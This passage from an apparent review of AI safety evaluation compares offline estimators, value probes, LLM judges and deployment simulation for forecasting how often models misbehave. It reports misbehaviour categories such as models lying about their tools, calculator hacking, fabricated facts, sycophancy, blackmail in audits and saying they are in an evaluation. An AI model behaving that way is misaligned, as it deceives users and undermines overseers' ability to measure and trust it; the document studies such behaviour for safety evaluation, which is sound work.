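*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that the problem remains in more recent work. It trained Q-networks only on recorded actions, without taking a maximum over actions during training, and then searched for the action with the highest value. On four datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the largest possible size, while the chosen actions averaged between 95% and 99%, close to the robot's limits. The paper attributes this to common networks extending trends in a straight line beyond the data, so a value that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. Layer normalisation, a popular fix, made almost no difference to the chosen actions. The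 paper's remedy combines layer normalisation with scaled-up rewards, and also trains the network to give very low values to impossible actions far outside the robot's range.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe overestimation as a serious problem. They shift the policy's actions towards those where a lower estimate of value is high. With the setting they use, this estimate is the average of two Q-networks' values minus half the gap between them, which equals the smaller of the two values. The two-network column of the table above uses the same calculation, and its estimates were too high by millions or more. The lower estimate can still help to choose actions, and Zhang and colleagues report that it improves two existing methods.

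These two papers evaluate a method mainly by how well the resulting policy performs. A value function can steer a robot well if it ranks actions roughly correctly, even if its estimates are far off. An evaluator needs accurate estimates, so good results on these benchmarks are only weak evidence that offline values can be used for prediction.

### Why a lower bound suits a safety decision

A developer who overestimates a model's safety may release something that harms people, while one who underestimates it loses some time to further testing. Because the first mistake is so much worse, it makes sense to act on a safety estimate that the true value is unlikely to fall below.

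A best guess also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 random responses and finds no misbehaviour. The best guess for the rate is zero, but a model that misbehaved 299 times per 100,000 would pass this test 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 299 per 100,000, which puts a lower bound of 99.7% on the safety value. The real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000, which is consistent with the bound but not with a guess of zero. With 100,000 clean responses, the best guess would still be zero, but the upper bound would fall to about 3 per 100,000.

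Conservative Q-learning bounds the expected reward, so the reward would have to be a safety outcome, such as 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, for the bound to apply to safety. The bound also has to be tight, because the rates of harmful responses are small. The ideal tuned model in the cleaners example gives the harmful recipe about 25 times per 100,000, and its conservative penalty is 0.18α. For the bound to show that this rate is below 100 per 100,000, α would have to be less than about 0.004 but still large enough to outweigh the sampling error. A method that is too cautious will give a bound no more useful than zero, which is a valid lower bound on every safety value.

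### Limits that apply to every method

Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this for the task relevant here, estimating the value of a given policy without trying to improve it.

The analysis represents each combination of situation and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of the features, so the evaluator only needs to find the weights. The second is that the data cover the features as evenly as possible. In ordinary prediction problems, these assumptions would be enough to get accurate answers from a moderate amount of data.

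For a task with H steps and d features, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H examples in the worst case to estimate the value to within a constant error with 90% probability. With ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. Even simple tasks can be this hard, with only two actions and a number of situations that grows in proportion to d times H. The difficulty comes from small errors that multiply at each step backward from the end of the task. For example, one standard method is right on average in these cases, but the spread of its estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps.

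This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that typical problems are this hard. Wang and colleagues say that avoiding this difficulty requires either data from a policy close to the evaluated one or considerably stronger assumptions about the value functions.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that offline learning can fail even under a stronger condition than coverage of features. This condition, called *concentrability*, limits how much more often a policy can reach any situation and action than they occur in the data. It is not enough even if the true value function is among those the learner considers. Learning offline from a reasonable amount of data also requires either stricter coverage or stronger assumptions about the value functions than ordinary prediction needs. Even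 with a fixed number of features, offline learning can need arbitrarily more data than learning by trial.

### What carries over to language models

The experiments above involve robots and games, and text differs from them in ways that remove some of the errors.

Adding a token to a response is deterministic, so model bias disappears within a single response. The lower bound from Wang and colleagues also no longer applies if only the finished response is scored, because the evaluator can let the candidate model write the whole response and then predict the score of the finished text. That is a one-step problem, which Wang and colleagues note is easy under their assumptions. But this approach requires running the candidate model, which reading values from stored text was supposed to avoid.

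This advantage ends when the user replies or a tool returns a result. Old conversations show how users responded to the old model's answers, but the candidate model will give different answers. A long conversation rarely occurs twice, so the records usually contain only one continuation, but an evaluator would want many. Model bias is therefore a problem again for conversations and agents.

DPO also avoids bootstrapping. Its loss compares two complete responses with a recorded choice, and no value estimate serves as the target for another. The runaway growth that Fujimoto and colleagues observed can't arise in this way. (A separate value network may still bootstrap, as the probe that Xu and colleagues used to find value neurons did, though without a maximum.)

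Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require taking a maximum either. Jin and colleagues show that the errors cancel on average if each estimate is unbiased and the policy is independent of the errors. That independence could hold for a safety classifier trained on data unrelated to the candidate model, but it does not hold for the implied reward, which comes from the same preference data as the tuned model. If labellers happened to overrate some kind of response, tuning makes such responses more common and also raises their implied reward.

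The formula for the implied value contains a smoothed maximum, which reduces the upward bias but does not remove it. Suppose that β is 1, that a very large number of responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and that the learned rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The implied value is then too high by about 0.5. A hard maximum would have a larger bias, which would keep growing with the number of responses.

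Developers can also reintroduce the maximum when they choose which checkpoint to release. If they estimate the safety of ten equally safe checkpoints and release the one with the best result, that result will overstate its safety by about 1.54 standard errors on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh data removes this bias.

The most serious remaining error comes from absent data, and it can occur without bootstrapping or a maximum. Suppose the preference data in the cleaners example compare only the helpful answer with the refusal, so the harmful recipe never appears. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probability of those two responses. A model that gives the recipe 10% of the time, the helpful answer 72.6% and the refusal 17.4% fits the data exactly as well as the ideal model. In that model, the implied reward is 0.19 for the helpful answer and 2.30 for the recipe.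 The log-ratio correctly reflects a tenfold increase in the recipe's probability, but it would be a mistake to read 2.30 as a sign that people approve of the recipe.

A real network doesn't set the probability of each response separately, so what it learns about refusals and helpful answers will also affect the probability of the recipe. There is some reason to expect this generalisation to work better for language models than for robots, because the networks in the robot experiments learned everything from one set of recordings, while a reference model has already learned a great deal about which texts are alike. But the theory doesn't guarantee it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, a method that relies only on the records can evaluate a policy exactly for every possible reward only if the policy never leaves the data. UltraFeedback's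 61,135 pairs contain at most 122,270 different responses, and a model that writes a few hundred words will almost never reproduce one of them exactly.

DPO is also fitted to the responses in the preference data, which other models may have written, and it can be least accurate on the responses the tuned model now tends to produce.

An evaluator who accepts these results would measure how likely the candidate model's responses are under the data source, report no value where they are very unlikely, and report a lower bound elsewhere. For long responses, the bound may be too low to be useful. If the χ² divergence between the candidate model and the data source is only 0.01 at every token, then over 1,000 tokens a conservative method that treats each token as an action subtracts about 10α from the estimate, and one that treats the whole response as a single action subtracts about 21,000α. Since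 a safety value can't exceed 1, the first bound is uninformative unless α is below 0.1, and the second unless α is below about 0.00005.

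## The view that a stated outcome should be estimated instead of an implied one

Researchers who hold the third view first choose an outcome to estimate, such as whether a response is safe. Their target is therefore a defined quantity that someone can check, whereas an evaluator who estimates an implied reward has to work out afterward what the number measures. Researchers who estimate a stated outcome still need data that cover the candidate's responses.

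The choice of outcome can change which policy scores higher. Suppose the evaluator picks the probability that people prefer the candidate's response to one from the reference model, with ties counting as half. In the household cleaners example, the ideal tuned model scores 55.1%. A policy that gives the helpful answer 95% of the time and the toxic gas recipe the other 5% scores 56.7%, because it never refuses and people prefer the helpful answer to a refusal. If the outcome is instead the probability of a safe response, the tuned model scores 99.98% and the other policy 95%. Both outcomes are well defined, but a developer could use only the second to identify the policy that shouldn't be released.

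### Three estimators

Suppose the evaluator has n prompts, each with a response from an older model π₀ and a label u, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The goal is to estimate the rate of harmful responses from a candidate model π, which is one minus the candidate's average safety value at the prompt.

The *direct method* trains a classifier û on the labelled responses and averages its predictions over the responses the candidate would give:

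direct estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) · û(xᵢ, y)

A real model has too many possible responses to compute the inner sum exactly, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling responses from the candidate. This requires running the candidate, but not collecting new labels.

*Importance weighting* is the textbook reweighting of old data, written as a formula:

weighted estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ, where wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

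This uses only real labels and needs no classifier. The candidate model doesn't have to generate any responses either, because the evaluator only calculates how probable the stored responses are under each model.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the old data to correct it:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · [uᵢ − û(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

The term in square brackets is the classifier's error on a stored response. Weighting these errors shows how far off the classifier would be, on average, on the candidate's responses.

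The next table applies all three to the cleaners example, with the reference model as the older model and the ideal tuned model as the candidate. It shows the estimated number of harmful responses per 100,000 with plenty of data. The true number is 25. The wrong classifier gives every helpful answer a 1% chance of being harmful. The wrong weights all equal 1, as if the two models were the same.

| Estimator | Both right | Wrong classifier | Wrong weights | Both wrong |
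|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25 | 831 | 25 | 831 |
| Importance-weighted | 25 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Doubly robust | 25 | 25 | 25 | 231 |

A false alarm rate of just 1% makes the direct estimate far too high, because helpful answers are much more common than harmful ones. The doubly robust estimator is correct if either of its two components is correct, hence its name. When both are wrong, it still subtracts 600 of the 807 false alarms, but the result is about nine times too high.

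Old data can give a more precise estimate than new responses. With 10,000 labelled responses from the reference model, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 per 100,000. If the evaluator instead sampled and labelled 10,000 responses from the tuned model, only two or three would be harmful, and the standard error would be about 16 per 100,000. Matching the precision of the old data would take around 400,000 new responses.

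This advantage disappears if the older model is the safer one. If the data instead come from the tuned model and the candidate gives the harmful recipe 1% of the time, each harmful response in the data has a weight of about 41. There is then a 9% chance that 10,000 responses contain none, which would make the estimated rate zero. Old data therefore give better estimates of misbehaviour that has become rarer than of new misbehaviour, which an evaluator has most reason to worry about.

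### Why long responses are hard

The weights in the example cause no problems because the model has only three responses. In real text, the weight is the product of the ratios for every token, so if the candidate assigns each token only 1.05 times the probability that the older model does, the weight reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens.

The *effective sample size* measures how much data remain after the weighting:

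effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same. For the 10,000 responses in the cleaners example it is about 8,470, so weighting loses little precision. But if 9,999 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 17,000, the effective sample size is 2.5, and the estimate depends mostly on the label of that one response.

This can happen even when some of the ratios are above 1 and others are below it. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A data set of 10,000 responses of 200 tokens each would then have an effective sample size of about 3.

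Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weighting on full-length responses. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and treated the responses of Llama 3.3 70B as the old data. The effective sample size was 0.6% of the data when they evaluated the same model with a different system prompt, 0.7% for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.4% for a configuration that gave deliberately bad responses. These percentages correspond to between 20 and 35 responses.

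Landesberg and Narayan also evaluated the original configuration with only the random seed changed. Its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. They suspect that the probabilities were unreliable, because of mismatches in how the text was split into tokens or randomness in the service that computed them. An evaluator with direct access to both models could avoid some of these problems.

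The next step, smoothing the weights, raised the effective sample size above 80% for every configuration but didn't help. The weighted estimates put pairs of configurations in the right order 47% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to the old data having too few responses typical of the new configurations. By its measure, 19% to 49% of the old responses were typical of the three changed configurations.

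There is probably a simpler explanation as well. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, and with equal weights the estimate is just the old model's average, whichever model is being evaluated. This would also explain why the smoothed estimates had a small average error, 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the deliberately bad configuration was left out, since the remaining configurations may have been about equally good. Using such an estimator to assess safety would be dangerous because it would rate a new model about as safe as the old one regardless of what had changed.

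The direct method, using fresh responses from each configuration, ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, and the doubly robust estimator ordered 94.1% correctly. The weights were so poor that the doubly robust estimator's correction added noise and no useful information.

One possible remedy is to stop treating every wording as a separate response. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses records of how users reacted to generated text, such as clicks on movie descriptions. Its method compares how likely each policy is to produce something similar to a stored sentence, which makes the weights smaller. The data then only need to contain something close to what the new policy would write. This would help with a harmful recipe that a model can word in millions of ways. But the method assumes that similar sentences have similar outcomes, and "never mix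 these two" is very similar to "mix these two" but gives the opposite advice. Kiyohara and colleagues also used the method to choose better prompts, not to estimate how often something goes wrong.

### Estimating agreement with human choices

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) were the first to state this problem formally for records of human preferences, in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. In their setting, an older model writes K responses to each prompt and people rank them. The value of a model is the probability that the first response it samples is the one people like best among the K. The goal is to estimate this probability for a new model without asking anyone to rank its responses.

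The researchers compared their estimators with the rewards that DPO and ordinary reward modelling learn. Those rewards predicted the absolute value so badly that the researchers left them out of that comparison. They did badly because they are on a different scale from the stated outcome, which is a probability, while a reward appears in the exponent of the preference formula. The researchers could still compare how well the rewards ranked policies, and their own best estimators ranked them better.

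The paper's main innovation is a version of importance weighting for sets. People's choice depends on which responses they see, and the paper assumes that it doesn't depend on the order in which the model wrote them. So the evaluator can weight by the probability of the set S instead of the ordered list:

set-based estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ν(Sᵢ | xᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ | xᵢ)] · π(aᵢ* | Sᵢ, xᵢ)

Here ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce the set in any order, and aᵢ* is the response people liked best. The last factor is the new model's probability of that response, rescaled so that the probabilities within the set sum to one.

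The cleaners example shows why this helps. Suppose the reference model wrote the helpful answer and the refusal, and we are evaluating the tuned model. With ordered lists, the weight is 1.38 if the helpful answer came first and 0.50 if the refusal did. With sets, it is 1.03 in both cases. Less variation in the weights means a larger effective sample size. If people rank every possible response, the set is always the same and the weight is exactly 1.

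In simulations with seven possible responses, a doubly robust version of the set-based estimator had the lowest error when the reward model had the right form. When the researchers added noise to the features that determine the true preferences, the direct method became less accurate than the weighted estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

The estimators were also tested on two language models, with 500 prompts and seven responses to each. Phi-3 served as the older model, and the models being evaluated were Phi-3, Llama 3 and mixtures of the two. The set-based weighted estimator did best when K was more than 2, and ordinary importance weighting did worst at every K. The direct method worked well when K was 2, but this was because the two best responses were nearly tied in most cases, so always guessing 50% would also have been accurate.

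This is much easier than evaluating a model that writes freely. Other models had written the seven responses, and the researchers rescaled Phi-3's and Llama 3's probabilities to add up to one across those seven, so neither model could give any other response. This setup removes the coverage problem, so it avoids most of the difficulty that Landesberg and Narayan ran into.

The outcome also does not measure safety, because it compares a model's responses only with one another. A model that always wrote two equally harmful responses would score 50%.

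Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, change both the outcome and the data it requires. Their outcome is the probability that people prefer the candidate's response to the reference model's, and they estimate it from ordinary preference pairs. For a pair y₁ and y₂, let z be 1 if people preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let ĝ be a model that predicts this choice. The estimate averages the following over all pairs:

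½ · [average of ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) over the candidate's responses y] + ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

The first half of the formula is the direct method, and the second half corrects it with weighted errors. The formula uses the probabilities of whole responses, so the evaluator doesn't have to list every possible response. It allows circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out. It also works when nobody knows exactly which model produced the data, as long as the evaluator can estimate the source's probabilities.

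The bias depends on the error in ĝ multiplied by the error in the estimated source, so halving both errors cuts it to about a quarter. In a test on movie reviews, where the true probability was 0.681, the researchers spoiled the preference model by having it guess at random and the source by substituting a model without fine-tuning. With both spoiled, the error was large and hardly improved after 800 pairs. With either one correct, the error fell substantially as data were added, and with both correct it was close to zero by 1,500 pairs.

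But the proof still assumes coverage, which means that the ratio between the candidate's and the source's probabilities must have a fixed upper limit. Double robustness protects against wrong models of the data but doesn't make up for missing data. The ratios can also still be large, and Xu, Ye and colleagues cap the largest ones to keep training stable when they use their estimator to train a model.

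### Predicting a safe ending

The other stated outcome is the safety value, or the probability of a safe ending. To learn it, Einbinder and colleagues had the model write 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts from each of three data sets that include many requests for harmful help: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which responses were safe. They then trained a small network to predict the final verdict from the model's internal activations at each token.

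This method applies a response's final verdict to every token, which *Predict, Don't React* warns against. But some responses with similar openings end safely and others don't, so the most accurate prediction after an opening is the proportion of those responses that end safely, which is the safety value.

A correct safety value can rise or fall from one token to the next, but the average change is zero, because any predictable change would already be part of the value. In the cleaners example, the reference model starts with a safety value of 99%. It opens with "Sure" 61% of the time, which lowers the value to 98.4%, and refuses the other 39% of the time, which raises it to 100%. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 99%.

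From this property, Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on false alarms. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely with probability p. Among its safe responses, the share whose value ever drops below a threshold c is at most

[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

If p is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the limit is 11%. The formula applies to the true value, not a network's estimate of it, so in practice the threshold is set using held-out safe responses. This keeps the false alarm rate near its target even if the network is poor, as long as later responses resemble the held-out ones.

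The network was good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a safe response above an unsafe one, was between 0.94 and 0.96 in every quarter of the response. Its probabilities were less accurate, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the data set and the part of the response. About 14% to 21% of the responses were unsafe, so the average error was roughly as large as the rate an evaluator would want to know.

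One likely cause is the training objective, which gives unsafe examples more weight than safe ones. This weighting helps a classifier learn from rare cases but distorts its probabilities. An evaluator could use a labelled sample to correct the probabilities, or train with a different objective.

Einbinder and colleagues built the network to steer a model rather than evaluate it. Their method, *value-filtered decoding*, rejects any next token whose estimated safety value is below a threshold and draws another. In one set of tests, it raised the share of responses judged safe from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails.

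These gains are weak evidence that the values are accurate. The researchers added random noise to the estimates, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the estimates. On HH-RLHF, the filtered model was still judged safe 94.5% of the time, slightly more often than without noise. Evidently, a filter can work well with values that would be useless for predicting a rate.

### Probes fitted on another model's conversations

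Learning a safety value requires examples of unsafe behaviour, and a well-behaved new model produces few. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) take the examples from an older or smaller model instead.

Their data come from automated audits, in which one language model plays the user over several turns and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for a particular behaviour. They studied 18 behaviours, including sycophancy and blackmail. The value at turn t is

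Vₜ = rₜ + 0.9 · Vₜ₊₁

where rₜ is the judge's score. A reply that scores 1 two turns later therefore adds 0.81 to the current value, so a conversation gets credit for heading towards the behaviour before it appears. Where an audit tried several continuations from the same point, the researchers used either their average value or the highest.

A *value probe* is a linear formula that predicts this number from the activations of the model under test. The researchers average each turn's activations at one layer over all the tokens, then fit a separate probe for each behaviour. Given one turn that the judge flagged and one that it didn't, the probes gave the flagged turn the higher value more than 80% of the time.

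To use a smaller model's conversations, the researchers keep the text and the judge's scores, and record the new model's activations as it reads the text, without having it write anything. They fitted probes this way on conversations with Gemma 3 4B, then tested whether the probes could pick out which conversations an audit should continue on three larger models. The table gives the highest judge score an audit reached, averaged over the 18 behaviours, for the probes that used the highest continuation value. A higher score means the audit found more misbehaviour.

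| How the audit chose conversations | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on the model's own conversations | 0.80 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Probe fitted on Gemma 3 4B's conversations | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Random choice | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

A different judge scored the last column, so its numbers can be compared only with one another. The borrowed probes did as well as the models' own and also worked on a model from the next generation. Whether they work across unrelated model families is unknown, because every model tested was a Gemma.

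A borrowed probe's ability to rank conversations carries over to a new model, but the level of its values doesn't, because the scores it was fitted to describe how the smaller model behaved. Even if the new model never misbehaved, the probe would have been fitted to the same scores and could still give some conversations a high value. The value also isn't a probability. It can reach about 7.2 over 12 turns, and it describes conversations in which the user is trying to bring the behaviour out. An evaluator can therefore use a borrowed probe to decide where to look in a new model, but not to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour.

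Probes can also learn features other than the behaviour they are meant to detect. In earlier experiments with simpler probes, Jao and Lampinen compared four methods of producing matched examples with and without a behaviour. Probes trained on examples from two of the methods had an AUC of 0.94 on examples produced by the same method, but only 0.51 and 0.43, no better than guessing, on examples produced by the other methods. One probe had apparently learned to recognise the writing style of the model that wrote the examples, and the other had learned their length. Training on an equal mixture of examples from all four methods raised the average AUC to 0.72.

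The judge can be misled in a similar way if it sees the name of the behaviour or the audit instructions. It may then give a high score because the conversation is about blackmail, even though the model did nothing wrong. Jao and Lampinen recommend showing the judge the scenario with the model's replies removed, which should produce scores near zero. They also recommend testing probes on scenarios that were not used to fit them.

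### The price is labels, and a judge to supply them

All of these methods need someone or something to decide which responses are safe, and the estimate depends on that decision. The judge that Einbinder and colleagues used had instructions to mark a response as unsafe if it contained an explicit slur, even when the response quoted the slur only to condemn it. That rule may suit some products, but a history teacher would probably want a different one. The safety value that the network learned is the probability that this judge will mark the response as safe. The same judge also scored the final results, so a systematic error in its decisions would have affected both training and testing.

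The researchers checked 280 of the judge's verdicts, half safe and half unsafe, and agreed with 91.4%. This agreement is high enough to compare methods, but not to measure a rare behaviour. Suppose the judge is wrong 8.6% of the time on safe and unsafe responses alike. If 12% of a model's responses are unsafe, the judge will label 18.5% unsafe. If the true rate is 35 per 100,000, it will label about 8,600 per 100,000 unsafe, nearly all of them wrongly.

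Landesberg and Narayan show how to correct a judge's scores, at least for estimating averages. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response for quality, and a more expensive model, GPT-5, stood in for human experts. With the uncorrected cheap scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. The researchers then had GPT-5 score a small share of the responses, learned how the cheap scores correspond to the expensive ones, and corrected the rest. When the intervals also allowed for the uncertainty in this correction, they contained the true average about 95% of the time.

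A correction learned on one model may fail on another, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling between 50 and 200 responses from each new model and checking that the average error is close to zero. Three of their four configurations passed. The one with deliberately bad responses failed because the corrected scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and evaluators would not have known the size of that error without the extra labels. The failure is worrying because evaluators most need accurate scores for models that have gone badly wrong.

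In another experiment, GPT-4o mini graded its own computer code, and its scores were too high by an average of 0.065. Evaluators should be wary of using a candidate model, or perhaps a closely related model, to judge the candidate's output.

The paper acknowledges that a check on the average can also miss errors that affect only a few responses. Safety failures are usually rare. If they occur in 35 of every 100,000 responses, an evaluator who wants to correct for false alarms would have to know the judge's false alarm rate to within about 10 per 100,000. This would take almost 8 million labelled safe responses if the judge wrongly flags 8.6% of them, and about 100,000 if it wrongly flags 0.1%.

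Having people review everything the judge flags takes much less work. In 100,000 responses, the second judge would flag about 135, which a few people could read in a day. Their review would remove the false alarms from the count, but the count would still leave out the harmful responses that the judge missed.

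## The view that the candidate model should simply be sampled

Testing an untried policy on patients could hurt them, but developers can safely run a language model that only writes text. They can have it answer stored questions without showing the answers to users. This gives them the candidate model's own responses, so they don't need to infer them from another model's data.

An evaluator who samples the candidate model doesn't need importance weights. The evaluator also doesn't use a learned value function, so extrapolation error no longer matters. For the question about household cleaners, the evaluator would ask the tuned model 100,000 times and count about 25 toxic gas recipes.

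Sampling doesn't settle which situations the model will meet or whether the judge labels its responses correctly. The mix of situations can affect the results as much as the model does. If one user message in 1,000 asks about mixing cleaners, the recipe appears about 0.025 times per 100,000 messages. If that share rises to one in 100, the rate rises tenfold even though the model hasn't changed. We can't estimate the rate from a hand-written set of test questions, because its author decided how often each question appears.

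Williams and colleagues therefore take the situations from recent conversations with real users. They call their method *deployment simulation*.

### Deployment simulation step by step

1. **Sample prefixes.** The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. For each one, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the *prefix*, and discards the rest.
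2. **Regenerate the next turn.** The candidate model writes a new response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the graders and predict.** The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for the language model that grades each kind. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
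5. **Check after release.** The evaluator runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. This shows whether the list was complete, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for this purpose, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories they forecast for GPT-5.4, 11 cover harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 cover the model's conduct, such as lying about its tools.

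The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release, then replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the final forecasts were still blind to the outcomes because nobody on the team looked at them until the next day.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses. A close match is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but not that the grades are correct. If GPT-5 Thinking missed half of all harassment, it would miss about half in both sets, and the forecast would still look accurate.

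### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed. Every model had an unsafe rate of zero on the test in that category, so there was no direction to predict. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine right compared with eight for the simulation.

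Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

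The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
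| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The data did not support the main registered hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast better than the assumption of unchanged rates. The test scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was.

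The simulation also beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation's forecasts were closer than an assumption of unchanged rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This is useful because assuming no change can never warn a developer of one, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But the developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so can't tell which forecasts to trust.

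Calculator hacking shows how misleading a bad forecast can be. The forecast was 85% below GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate more than tripled. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 responses and the new rate to about 70.

The audit has a better but very short record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that an audit of simulated responses would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, they audited real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, with a 99.5% chance of at least ten. The conclusion also assumes that the audit would notice anything that occurs ten times.

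### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued prefixes from its own deployment. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

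forecast / real rate = (forecast / same-model simulation) × (same-model simulation / real rate)

The first ratio on the right is the *prefix error*. It compares two simulations that use the same model and environment but different conversations. The second ratio is the *environment error*, because only the environment differs, while the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast right by luck, if the environment halves the rate of some behaviour and the older prefixes double it.

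For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a developer can repair a pipeline but can't control what users will ask.

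Prefix error could still be larger in future. People used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2, but a model with important new abilities might attract different requests. Rates also vary from week to week while the same model is in use. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of it. Williams and colleagues now think that prefixes from the most recent weeks would have been better than prefixes from the whole deployment.

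OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's later use of the method. In a same-model simulation of GPT-5.5, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. OpenAI also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels out any distortion that affects both equally but not one that affects only the new model. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

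The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, contained no calculator hacking. This is less reassuring because the earlier pipeline missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the pipeline too much. The fifth step, checking forecasts after release, makes the method trustworthy, but it only works if the developer keeps the measurements comparable until then.

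### Whether the model can tell

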